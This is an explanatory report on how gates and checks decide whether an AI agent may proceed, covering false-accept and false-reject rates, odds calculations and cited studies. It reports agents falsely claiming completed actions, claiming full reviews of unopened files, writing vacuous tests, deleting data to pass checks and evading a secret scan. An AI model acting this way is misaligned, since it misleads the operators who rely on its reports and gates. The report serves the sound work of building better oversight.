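# When May an AI Agent Proceed? All-or-Nothing Gates and Graded Confidence with Imperfect Checks

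## Gates, checks and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, calls a tool such as a file editor or a booking system, reads the result, and continues until it decides that it has finished. A step is a unit of the agent's work that ends in a state someone can inspect, such as an edited file or a changed database record. Each step starts from the state the previous step left, so an unnoticed early error can spoil much of the later work.

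A gate is a rule that decides whether an agent advances to the next step or holds, based on the results of checks that a program runs on the state. Software engineers have long used a similar method in the V-model, a common scheme for organising projects in which every stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose applying this scheme to agents. They object that in the usual design a single model both chooses each action and judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can overrule it.

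The choice of rule matters because checks make mistakes. A gate that requires every check to pass will block some good steps, while one that allows a few failures will let some bad steps proceed.

### Why the agent's own word is not enough

The simplest gate is to ask the agent whether the step worked. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where this failed. An agent booking flights in a web browser clicked on the page, waited, and reported success without taking the snapshot that would have shown the outcome. It then created two real calendar events, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The error began in the booking step and carried over into the calendar entries.

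How often agents claim to have done something they haven't depends a great deal on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks by eight families of models, in a benchmark that judges success by the final state of the database. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not happened. On telecom tasks the figure was 3%. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could also check the state and act on it. Advani suspects that this independent verification explains the difference, though one such domain is not enough to establish the cause.

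Those agents failed at a difficult task, but agents also fail at tasks that are merely long. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reading a set of files, all of which fit in the model's context window, and reporting on them. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if one distinctive line of it appeared in the agent's tool results. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Newer and stronger models also left files unopened. Claude Fable 5 had the best record, and it opened every file in only 47 runs out of 100. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

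*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents operate robots, suggests that agents often claim success despite having evidence that they failed. Among failed episodes, 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex ended in a claim of completion. On a subset of the tasks, a fresh model saw only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims as false and 80.9% of Codex's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a compatible view in a March 2026 account of its own coding agents. Agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre, and making a separate evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making the original agent self-critical.

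Operators also can't rely on tools to raise an error when an agent makes a mistake. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. When an agent cancels a reservation against the rules, the tool raises no error because it checks only that the reservation exists. The rules on which fares a customer may cancel are in a written policy that the agent is instructed to follow.

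### From state to decision

A check, or predicate in computer science, is a yes-or-no question about the state. Pitsane and Mogale (2026), in *Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy*, use four kinds for software work: whether a file exists, whether it contains certain text, whether code parses, and whether a command finishes without an error. They distinguish the claimed state, which their program extracts from the agent's written output, from the actual state, which it obtains by querying the files and running the tests. The checks use only the actual state, so writing "all tests pass" does not help an agent pass them.

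The gate then applies its rule to the answers. Rules come in three families:

- A strict gate advances only if every check passes.
- A tolerant gate advances as long as the number or share of failed checks stays within a set limit.
- A graded rule combines the results into a score or a probability, and advances if that figure reaches a threshold.

Anthropic's system included a strict gate. An evaluator graded each block of work against several criteria, each with its own threshold, and the whole block failed if it fell below any one of them. Pitsane and Mogale use a graded rule, which multiplies a running confidence figure by the share of checks passed. If the threshold is set to its maximum of 1, their gate can open only when every check passes, so the same formula can be graded or strict.

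The agent moves on if the gate opens and usually retries the step if it stays shut. In Pitsane and Mogale's system, the program adds the list of failed checks to the agent's instructions before the retry. Retries have to run out at some point, and then the system must escalate to a person or halt. For Afoud and Wu, something counts as a check only if the program that runs the loop enforces its verdict, because an agent can ignore advice. They also require the agent to decline once the retries run out and to name the level at which it failed. A caller can use "failed at step four, wrong answer type" more safely than a plausible but unverified answer.

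Gates differ in when they act. Anthropic's evaluator inspected finished work, which is fine for code that an agent can rewrite. Reddy and colleagues put their gates before the action. Each gate checks the proposed tool call together with the current database, and if it rejects the call, the call never runs and the agent receives a reason and may plan again. For a step that nobody can undo, such as sending money, only a gate before the action helps. If a gate's own code crashes, the call goes through by default. This keeps a bug in the gate from blocking good work, but it also lets any call through while the bug lasts.

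### False accepts and false rejects

Pitsane and Mogale prove that their gate, in its strict setting, never opens while a required property is missing. The proof assumes that a check never passes when the property it tests for is absent. Many real checks do not meet this condition, and even one that does can miss errors it does not test for. A gate can err by passing a wrong step (a false accept) or by rejecting a correct one (a false reject).

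Two rates describe any check, and equally any gate built out of checks. The false-accept rate, α, is the probability that a wrong step passes. The true-accept rate, β, is the probability that a correct step passes, so the false-reject rate is 1 − β. (Statistics textbooks often use β for an error rate. Here a high β is good.)

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured both rates for a program that inspects an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. The test set had 9,930 commands, 1,986 of them valid. The full version of the program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. In the notation above, α is 4.2% and β is 90%.

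Neither α nor β means much alone. Althoubi observes that a verifier that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, since its α and β are both zero. A verifier that admits everything has a β of 100% but catches nothing. A single figure can also mislead in less extreme cases. Althoubi also tried a reduced version that checks only whether the command parses and whether the program it names exists. It never flagged a valid command, so it would look flawless to someone who considered only false rejects, but it let through half of the invalid commands.

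The two errors also have different consequences. After a false reject, the agent has to try again or somebody has to spend a few minutes on the problem, but the agent at least learns that something is wrong. A false accept goes unnoticed at the time, and later steps build on it. Althoubi takes this as a reason to tolerate some false rejects. That seems right for most agent work, although false rejects matter more when repeating a step takes a lot of time or money.

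### What one gate does to the odds

An operator mostly wants to know how far to trust a step that the gate has accepted. The accepted-step reliability, r, is the probability that such a step is correct. It depends on α and β, and on p, the share of steps that were correct before any checking.

The derivation takes three lines. Out of all steps, a share pβ is correct and passes. A share (1 − p)α is wrong and passes anyway. The accepted steps are these two groups together, so

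r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of correct steps for every wrong one. Before the gate the odds are p / (1 − p). After it they are pβ / ((1 − p)α), and hence

odds after = odds before × β/α.

This is Bayes' rule applied to a gate, and it is the central result of a general theory of checking in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026). The factor β/α is the likelihood ratio of a pass, the probability that a correct step passes divided by the probability that a wrong step passes.

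Aksu's example has p = 0.55, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. Out of 1,000 steps, 550 are correct and 450 are wrong. The gate accepts 440 of the correct steps and 90 of the wrong ones, so r is 440/530, or 83%, up from 55% before the gate. The odds that a step is correct rise from 1.22 to 4.89, a factor of four, which is 0.8 divided by 0.2. The gate also rejects 110 correct steps, which r does not measure, so a fuller description of a gate needs the acceptance rate as well, here 53%.

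Several things follow from the formula. A gate that passes correct and wrong steps equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were, however many steps it rejects. If α is zero and β is not, every accepted step is correct. Anywhere in between, one gate can multiply the odds by β/α and no more. (Several gates in a row multiply the odds again each time, provided that their errors are independent.)

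The formula also shows that a command accepted by Althoubi's full version is more likely to be valid than one accepted by the reduced version. The full version refuses one valid command in ten but accepts only 4.2% of invalid ones, so its ratio is 0.90/0.042, or about 21. The reduced version accepts every valid command and half of the invalid ones, so its ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. Suppose that 80% of an agent's commands are valid, so that the odds start at 4 to 1. Passing the full version raises the odds to about 86 to 1, which makes r 98.8%. Passing the reduced version raises them to 8 to 1, which makes r 88.9%.

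These reliabilities hold only for the stated p. In Althoubi's test set, one command in five was valid, and the full version, with the same α and β, gives an r of only 84%. Because r depends on the quality of the incoming work, it is of little use for judging a gate unless that quality is also reported.

Aksu's derivation also assumes that the check's chance of error depends only on whether the work is correct, not on how the agent produced it. But a check may be good at catching one kind of mistake and poor at catching another. Althoubi's full version caught every command that was malformed or named a nonexistent program, but missed 8.4% of those with an invalid option. The α of 4.2% is an average over a test set with equal numbers of each sort. For an agent whose only mistakes are invalid options, α would be 8.4%, the ratio would fall by half to about 11, and r in the 80% case would drop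 from 98.8% to 97.7%. The loss is small here, but it can be far larger when a gate combines many checks and some errors are visible to only one of them.

### The running example

One case in which everything is known helps us compare rules on equal terms. The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to be round.

An agent performs a step correctly 80% of the time, and ten checks then run on the result. Each check fails correct work 2% of the time, independently of the others. A wrong step contains either a local defect or a spread defect. Only one check can detect a local defect, such as a rounding error in a currency conversion that only one test covers. That check catches the defect 95% of the time, and the other nine behave as they would on correct work. A spread defect, such as one caused by editing an outdated copy of a file, makes each of the ten checks fail with probability one half,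 again independently.

| Kind of step | Probability that a check fails |
|---|---|
| Correct (80% of steps) | 2% for each of the ten checks |
| Wrong, with a local defect | 95% for the one check that can see it; 2% for each of the other nine |
| Wrong, with a spread defect | 50% for each of the ten checks |

The example does not specify how many of the wrong steps have local defects and how many have spread ones. The split varies by task, and an operator rarely knows it in advance.

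## How a check passes bad work or fails good work

The running example assumes that each check's error rate is known. In practice, someone has to measure it, and the measurement helps only if it includes the kinds of mistakes that occur when the check is used.

### Partial coverage

A check can pass bad work because it tests only part of what the task requires. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests grade each patch, or code change, that an agent submits. In one task, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program as text, so a correct patch converts a numeric password to text. The only test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

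The local defects in the running example are errors of this sort. For the nine checks that cannot detect such a defect, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence about the defect.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing patches are wrong on five coding benchmarks. For each passing patch, one agent looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the patch only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 passing patches, 1,545 (34.4%) had at least one test count against them.

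That figure is the share of accepted work that is wrong (1 − r), not the share of wrong work that is accepted (α). The published counts also give a rough estimate of α if we assume that every patch the benchmark rejected was wrong.

| Benchmark | Attempts that were correct | Accepted attempts that were wrong (1 − r) | Wrong attempts that were accepted (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
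| SkillsBench | 52.9% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 16.5% | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of accepted work that is wrong varies sevenfold, while α hardly moves. The five test suites seem to leak about equally, and SWE-Marathon looks worst mainly because agents fail most of its tasks. (The counts for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon are small, and α would be higher everywhere if the benchmarks also rejected some valid patches, which they do.)

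Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong on SWE-bench Verified vary. Yu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests and rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard agents. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems that put the figure at 7.8%, close to the 7.6% in the table. The two studies used different agents and different standards of proof. Yao and colleagues object that tests derived from the reference solution can penalise choices that the task left open. When they ran the SWE-ABS method on three of their own benchmarks and audited its rejections, they confirmed only about half, so the 19.8% may be too high.

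Contest sites have the same problem with human-written programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 faulty submissions, across 74 of 106 problems, that passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site.

The designer of a gate usually has to write its checks before seeing the work, which seems to be a serious handicap. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests from only the task and the reference solution. Those tests caught 13.4% of the patches that the full audit had refuted. Adding tests from audits of a few patches per task raised this to 72.4%, but about half of the patches that the enlarged suite rejected had survived the full audit.

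### Vacuity

A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing or empty. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found one in their own bookkeeping task. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. An agent could therefore pass on its first attempt by deleting every transaction. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

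A reviewer who reads such a gate line by line will find nothing wrong, because both conditions are correct. But any claim about every member of an empty set is true, so the gate passes when no transactions are left. The repaired gate first checks that the original transactions still exist. It lists their identifiers and fails if any are missing, so it also catches an agent that deletes only some of them.

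Sometimes a check finds nothing to test because of how it searches. Another gate in the same collection looked for invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear, and then compared each match with that list. When a document cited the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", whose reporter was not on the list, the gate found no citations and passed the document. Invented citations are especially likely to name unlisted reporters, so the gate was especially likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch.

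Agents write vacuous checks too. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark without independent hidden tests, two language models inspected the tests that agents had added to a project. They flagged tests that would pass whatever the code did in 25.5% of Qwen3's judged runs and 17.9% of Gemini 3.1's. The other five agents rarely wrote such tests.

### Self-attestation

A check is self-attested if the party being checked controls the answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent whose rules forbid it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The obvious check reads the field, but the agent writes that field, so the check establishes only that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it.

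Pitsane and Mogale's separation of claimed from actual state does not quite solve this, because the consent field is in a real database that a program can query but still records only what the agent claimed. Rhodes therefore allows a check only if it reads fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write. A rule that needs any other field goes to a judge.

Requiring the artifact to exist fixes vacuous checks, but it doesn't help here because no artifact is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three self-attested checks in the software around their gates. One tested an installer against a stand-in for the real system. The stand-in reported success for every installation, so the test kept passing even though many real systems refused the installation. To be useful, a stand-in must refuse what the real system would refuse.

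### Refusing valid work

Checks also fail good work, often because they accept only one way of doing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, and in 35.5% the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One such task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs.

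The audit covered hard tasks, so the 59.4% does not extend to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks in the audit alone make up 16% of the 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests let incomplete fixes through. In an overly strict test described by The Decoder, the task description called for one space, but the hidden test required two.

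Security measures can also make a check fail good work. Some graders cut off network access so that agents cannot download the answer, and supply only the software packages that the reference solution uses. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reconstructed such a grader and ran it on 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted. Six failed, but all six passed once they had the packages they needed. The researchers chose these tasks because they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 is not a typical rate.

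False rejects may get less attention than they deserve. Before building their measuring system, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faulty gates by hand and compared each fault with the gate's own documentation. The documentation covered three of the four false accepts and neither of the two false rejects. Six cases prove little, but a plausible explanation is that people who write a check think about what bad work it might pass and can't document valid inputs that never occurred to them. *CodeAssay* (2026) is a benchmark whose creators repaired its tests and descriptions. The repairs changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the old tests had erred about equally in both directions.

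### Flaky checks

A flaky check gives different answers on repeated runs of the same work. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Ding and colleagues saw flakiness cause both kinds of error. One reference solution failed one of three identical runs, and one patch that the benchmark had rejected passed a single run after failing all the others.

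Flakiness can be rare. The same researchers re-ran 1,929 evaluations of coding agents three times each and took the majority verdict. Rebuilding the software environment changed that verdict in 16 cases, or 0.83%. The rate may be higher where agents write the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that an automatic scan flagged possible flakiness at an average rate of 0.435 in agents' tests and 0.301 in people's, mainly because agents were careless with random values and file access. The scan detects only suspicious patterns, so many flagged tests may be stable in practice.

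Running a flaky check several times and taking the majority result reduces this noise. It does not help with the other faults described so far, because a check that cannot detect an error will miss it every time.

### A judge that ignored half its instructions

Where no simple test exists, operators often ask a language model to judge the work. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined one such judge on their own company's platform. It scored sets of training examples from 0 to 1, and the platform did not train on sets that scored too low. The judge's prompt contained instructions to reward breadth (many distinct tasks) and penalise imbalance (a few tasks supplying most of the examples), along with a numerical measure of the imbalance.

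Wang and Qi varied the imbalance and held everything else fixed. In the deployed setting, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four fifths. It also returned 0.250 when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt. They call this unchanging score "silent gate collapse". The platform's operators had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score.

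The fault, a constant score, appeared in 9 of the 37 configurations tested, all of which used the smallest of three judge models. Both larger models responded to the imbalance on identical inputs. An operator therefore has to test a judge again after any change of model, prompt or request format. Wang and Qi's test takes little effort. It removes the property that the judge should assess and checks whether the score changes. They fixed the fault by replacing the vague instruction with a bound, under which the score could be at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge followed the new instruction in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording.

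A judge that does respond to the evidence can still be wrong fairly often. On airline customer-service tasks, Wang and Qi compared another model judge with a program that mainly inspected the final database. The judge's α was 10% and its β only 79%. (If a deterministic check must pass as well, adding a judge cannot raise α, though it can lower β.)

### What a fixed check can settle

Fixed checks are cheaper and easier to audit than judges, but they can't apply rules that call for judgement, such as whether a conflict of interest is "material". They can check whether a firm sent a disclosure within three business days, because that takes only arithmetic on two dates. Rhodes asked four models from three laboratories to sort 832 conditions into those a fixed check can decide and those that need judgement. The conditions came from sources including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage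 regulator FINRA, and the rules of the credit agent.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on regulatory text, where two of them leaned towards "checkable" and two towards "needs judgement". On the credit agent's 73 conditions, all four shifted towards "checkable". Depending on the model, they gave that label to between 29% and 71% of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, though the percentages are rough with so few conditions. Field names such as "customer_consent_logged" probably contributed, since they make a rule look like a database lookup.

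Rhodes then tested the checks. A model wrote a check for each condition, and the system admitted the check only if it read fields the agent could not write, gave a different answer when those fields changed, and gave the same answer when a program reworded the record. Fixed checks replaced the judge for 20 of the 73 conditions (27.4%), but three of those 20 needed judgement. Trusting the four models whenever they were unanimous would have automated 56.2% of the conditions, with seven mistakes. Precision was nearly the same (85% against 83%), so the extra testing reduced the number of mistakes largely by automating fewer conditions. An admitted check can also cover only part of its rule, as when one check tested a single clause of a three-clause rule.

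Bhardwaj and colleagues are more optimistic. All their gates are deterministic, and four faults they had classified as impossible to check mechanically turned out to be checkable when someone tried. But some of their checks only loosely match the judgements they replace. They turned "readable prose" into an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which a program can compute reliably but unreadable prose can easily satisfy. Replacing a judgement with a fixed check in this way removes the judge's inconsistency but brings back the problem of partial coverage.

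### Measuring the two rates

To measure α, a tester needs work known to be wrong, and to measure β, work known to be correct. People who write a check and then invent wrong work to test it tend to invent the same faults they had in mind when they wrote the check, so a good result shows little more than that the check catches the faults they expected.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead start from finished work that the gate has accepted and use a program to alter it. Some edits destroy the work, for instance by emptying a file or replacing its text with filler. Others leave it correct. The program must not use any information about the gate. An automatic test inspects the program's source code and fails if the code imports a gate, reads a gate's source, treats a particular task differently by name, or launches another program. This blocks the obvious ways of using such information, but the same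 people still wrote the tasks, the gates and the edits.

The type of edit determines whether an altered file is labeled good or bad before the gate runs. This matters because testers normally discard altered programs that turn out to be equivalent to the original. If a tester counted a file as equivalent whenever the gate passed it, every false accept would drop out of the sample, and the measured false-accept rate α would be zero however bad the gate was.

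The false-accept rate, α, must also be calculated over broken artifacts only, and the false-reject rate, β, over correct ones only. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' test sets contained no correct artifacts, so they reported its β as "not measured". Reporting "no false rejects" would have been true only because there were no correct artifacts to reject. Missing results can also distort a rate. At one stage, 84 of their 233 altered artifacts produced only a message that the gate could not run. Leaving these out of the denominator made the false-accept rate look perfect, because the hard cases were no longer counted.

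A count of zero errors still needs an interval. If a gate's true false-accept rate is α, the probability of seeing no false accept in n independent trials is (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for α gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The same formula applies to false rejects. Ding and colleagues ran 59 accepted patches through a grader without network access, and it rejected none, so the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%. They would have needed 99 patches with no rejections to bring that upper limit below 3%. Showing that a check rejects at most 2% of correct work, the rate assumed in the running example, takes 149 correct results with no rejections.

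The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. All four false accepts by Wang and Qi's airline judge came from a single task that the agent had attempted four times. The upper bound on α is near 20% if each run counts as a trial, but near 37% if each task does.

### From zero to 23.3%

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to a catalogue of 69 loops, each of which pairs a task with a gate and a limit on attempts. The tasks cover law, finance, medicine, infrastructure, documentation and software. All the gates had passed review and shipped. The mechanical edits covered 57 loops. For a second test set, five AI agents saw a task's stated purpose but not its gate, and wrote edits that met the literal requirement but defeated its intent. One split a password in two so that a scan for secrets would miss it. Others deleted the faulty item instead of repairing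 it.

The study found 47 gate defects. In 20 cases a gate accepted broken work, and in 14 more it still did so after a partial repair. Two gates rejected correct work, and 11 reported that they could not run when they should have reported a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as vacuity, but the two gates that rejected correct work were not vacuous.

They repaired the gates and reran the tests. The gates now accepted none of 209 broken artifacts, 171 from the mechanical edits and 38 from the agents, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on α. (The paper's interval is slightly more cautious than the formula above.) The gates also rejected none of 62 correct artifacts, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the false-reject rate.

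The researchers then froze the gates and tried a new family of edits. The old mechanical edits had destroyed whole files, while the new ones kept the structure and removed the content, leaving headings with nothing beneath them or functions that do nothing. The new edits produced 21 apparent false accepts among 67 artifacts. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed all 21 and removed seven because the edit had not really broken the work. For example, a rule that tests must not contain a fixed waiting time still holds when the tests are empty. That left 14 false accepts among 60 artifacts, or 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

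Three of the 14 came from a fault the team already knew. They had repaired one gate that accepted a document with all the required headings and no text, but three other gates still had the same fault. The old edits could not expose it because they removed the headings along with the text.

The earlier bound of 1.8% was calculated correctly, but it applied only to defects like those the team had just used to repair the gates, for which a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Suppose that 80% of steps are correct and that the gate never rejects correct work. With an α of 1.8%, r is 99.6%, so about one accepted step in 220 is wrong. With an α of 23.3%, r is 94.5%, and about one in 18 is wrong. The 23.3% figure is not the gates' true α either, because nobody knows how often real agents produce hollow documents. Any quoted rate applies only to a particular gate and mix of defects, and a rate measured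 on the defects that guided the gate's repair is close to worthless as a forecast.

### Agents' own checks

Studies can avoid artificial defects by using the mistakes that agents actually make. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for the checks that agents run on their own work. It covers ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each run, language models identified the first point when the agent had a complete solution and classified the result of the agent's later checks. The researchers then rebuilt the solution from that point and ran the benchmark's official tests on it.

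The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. They passed 90.3% of the correct solutions and detected 61.4% of the wrong ones, so α was just under 39%. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by only about 2.3. Since most first solutions were wrong, a solution that passed had roughly even odds of being correct (r = 51.5%). The official tests may also pass some wrong solutions, in which case 51.5% is too high.

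An error report was much better evidence than an approval, because 92.7% of the solutions in which agents found an error were wrong. Agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, so the agents' later work was valuable despite their unreliable approvals.

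## Requiring every check to pass

An operator who distrusts an agent will naturally choose a strict gate. But when checks make mistakes, each check added to a strict gate tends to lower both α and β, so the gate lets through less good work as well as less bad work.

### What an open gate guarantees

The guarantee that Pitsane and Mogale prove for their own gate holds for any strict gate. If no check ever passes a false property, then every checked property holds when the gate opens, because the gate opens only when all the checks pass. The argument doesn't depend on the agent, so it applies even if the agent is careless or dishonest.

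The guarantee covers only the properties that someone wrote a check for. In a pilot study, Afoud and Wu gave an agent a question with four linked parts. The agent had to find a footballer's birthplace, then the navigator who explored that continent's eastern coast for England, and finally the navigator's son. It found the birthplace (Guadalajara, Mexico), named the wrong navigator, and went on from there to James Cook. These intermediate answers passed every check because each was non-empty, of the right type and present in a retrieved paragraph, and no check compared the answers with one another.

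Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, set out what it takes to get from "every checked property holds" to "the task is done". Their system controls physical devices, and they prove that it declares a task complete only when it is complete, on five assumptions:

- The definitions behind the checks describe the task correctly.
- Evidence that the system accepts as positive is sound.
- Earlier evidence is still true when the system relies on it.
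- Every action and every declaration of completion goes through the system.
- The required properties together amount to the goal.

The third is easy to overlook. A check may find a cabinet open, but the cabinet may close before a robot tries to put something inside.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds even when checks are unreliable. Their software marks a step as done only after recording a passing verdict from its gate, whatever the agent claims. This guarantees that a passing verdict exists, but the work may still be wrong. If a check can pass a false property, an open gate can't establish anything about the work with certainty. We can still apply the odds formula, with α and β now describing the gate as a whole.

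### Adding another check

Adding a required check to any gate can only remove steps from the set that the gate accepts. This is true of both wrong and correct steps, so neither α nor β can rise, and false rejects therefore cannot fall.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use this result to decide when it is safe to add a language-model judge to a deterministic gate. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or about independence. Even if the judge is erratic, or an attacker has planted text that causes it to pass bad work, the work must still pass the deterministic gate.

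The result reverses if either check can open the gate alone. The gate then accepts every wrong step that either check accepts, so adding the judge cannot lower α and may raise it. False rejects cannot rise, but an attacker now only needs to get a wrong step past the judge. For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software reports an error if anyone configures a combination other than "all must pass".

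| Rule for two checks | False-accept rate (α) | True-accept rate (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | At most the lower of the two | At most the lower of the two |
| Either may open the gate | At least the higher of the two | At least the higher of the two |

Adding a check can make accepted work less reliable, because r depends on the ratio of β to α, and the check can reduce β proportionally more than α. Suppose that 80% of steps are correct and a gate has an α of 20% and a β of 80%, so that r is 94.1%. Now add a judge that often passes wrong steps because their explanations sound confident. Independently of the gate, it passes 80% of wrong steps but only 50% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, the number of wrong steps accepted falls from 40 to 32, as the theorem requires, but the number of correct steps accepted falls from 640 to 320, so r drops to 90.9%. A new check raises r only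 if it passes correct steps more often than wrong ones, among the steps that the other checks already accept.

The theorem also covers only a single verdict on a given piece of work. An agent that retries after each rejection gets more chances to pass the gate with faulty work.

### The running example under a strict gate

With ten independent checks, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the ten separate probabilities.

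| Kind of step | Calculation | Probability that the gate opens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98¹⁰ | 81.7% |
| Wrong, with a local defect | 0.05 × 0.98⁹ | 4.2% |
| Wrong, with a spread defect | 0.5¹⁰ | 0.1% |

If 800 of 1,000 steps are correct, the gate accepts 654 of them and rejects 146. If the 200 wrong steps all have local defects, the gate also accepts about 8 of those, so r is 98.7%. The correct steps then make up 43% of everything it rejects, so a rejection is rather weak evidence that anything is wrong. If the wrong steps all have spread defects, the gate accepts only about one wrong step in every 5,000 steps, and r is 99.97%.

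For local defects, the likelihood ratio of the whole gate is 0.98¹⁰ / (0.05 × 0.98⁹), which simplifies to 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, the same as for the one useful check alone. Used by itself, that check would give the same r and reject 16 correct steps instead of 146. The other nine help with spread defects and with local defects that only they can detect, so an operator who doesn't know which defects to expect has to run all ten on every step and accept the extra rejections.

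These figures assume that the checks err independently. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a bound for pairs of diagnostic tests that doesn't need this assumption. In the notation used here, the β of a two-check strict gate is at least β₁ + β₂ − 1. Extended to ten checks, the bound puts β between 80% and 98%, so 81.7% is close to the worst case. The false-accept rate depends much more on independence, and for spread defects α could be as high as 50% if the checks all missed the same steps. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* observes that medical studies commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another. Gate designers also tend to lack this information about their checks.

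### How false rejects accumulate

If each of n independent checks rejects correct work 2% of the time, a gate that requires every check to pass will reject a correct step with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

With 35 checks, the gate rejects more than half of all correct work. For a gate with ten checks to reject only 5% of correct work, each check can reject only about 0.5% of it. Showing that a single check meets this limit takes about 585 correct results without a rejection, by the formula for zero errors in the previous section. Showing that the gate as a whole rejects less than 5% of correct work takes only 59 correct steps without a rejection.

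An operator can run fewer checks by stopping at the first failure. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that this leaves every acceptance probability unchanged. In the running example, rejecting a step with a spread defect would take about two checks on average instead of ten. However, the agent learns of only one failure before it tries again.

The table may still oversimplify, because real false rejects are often concentrated in a few broken gates. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to write a result-checking program for each of 222 agent tasks. They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included several valid solutions to most tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For the nine models whose records the researchers analysed in detail,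 at least 88% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not.

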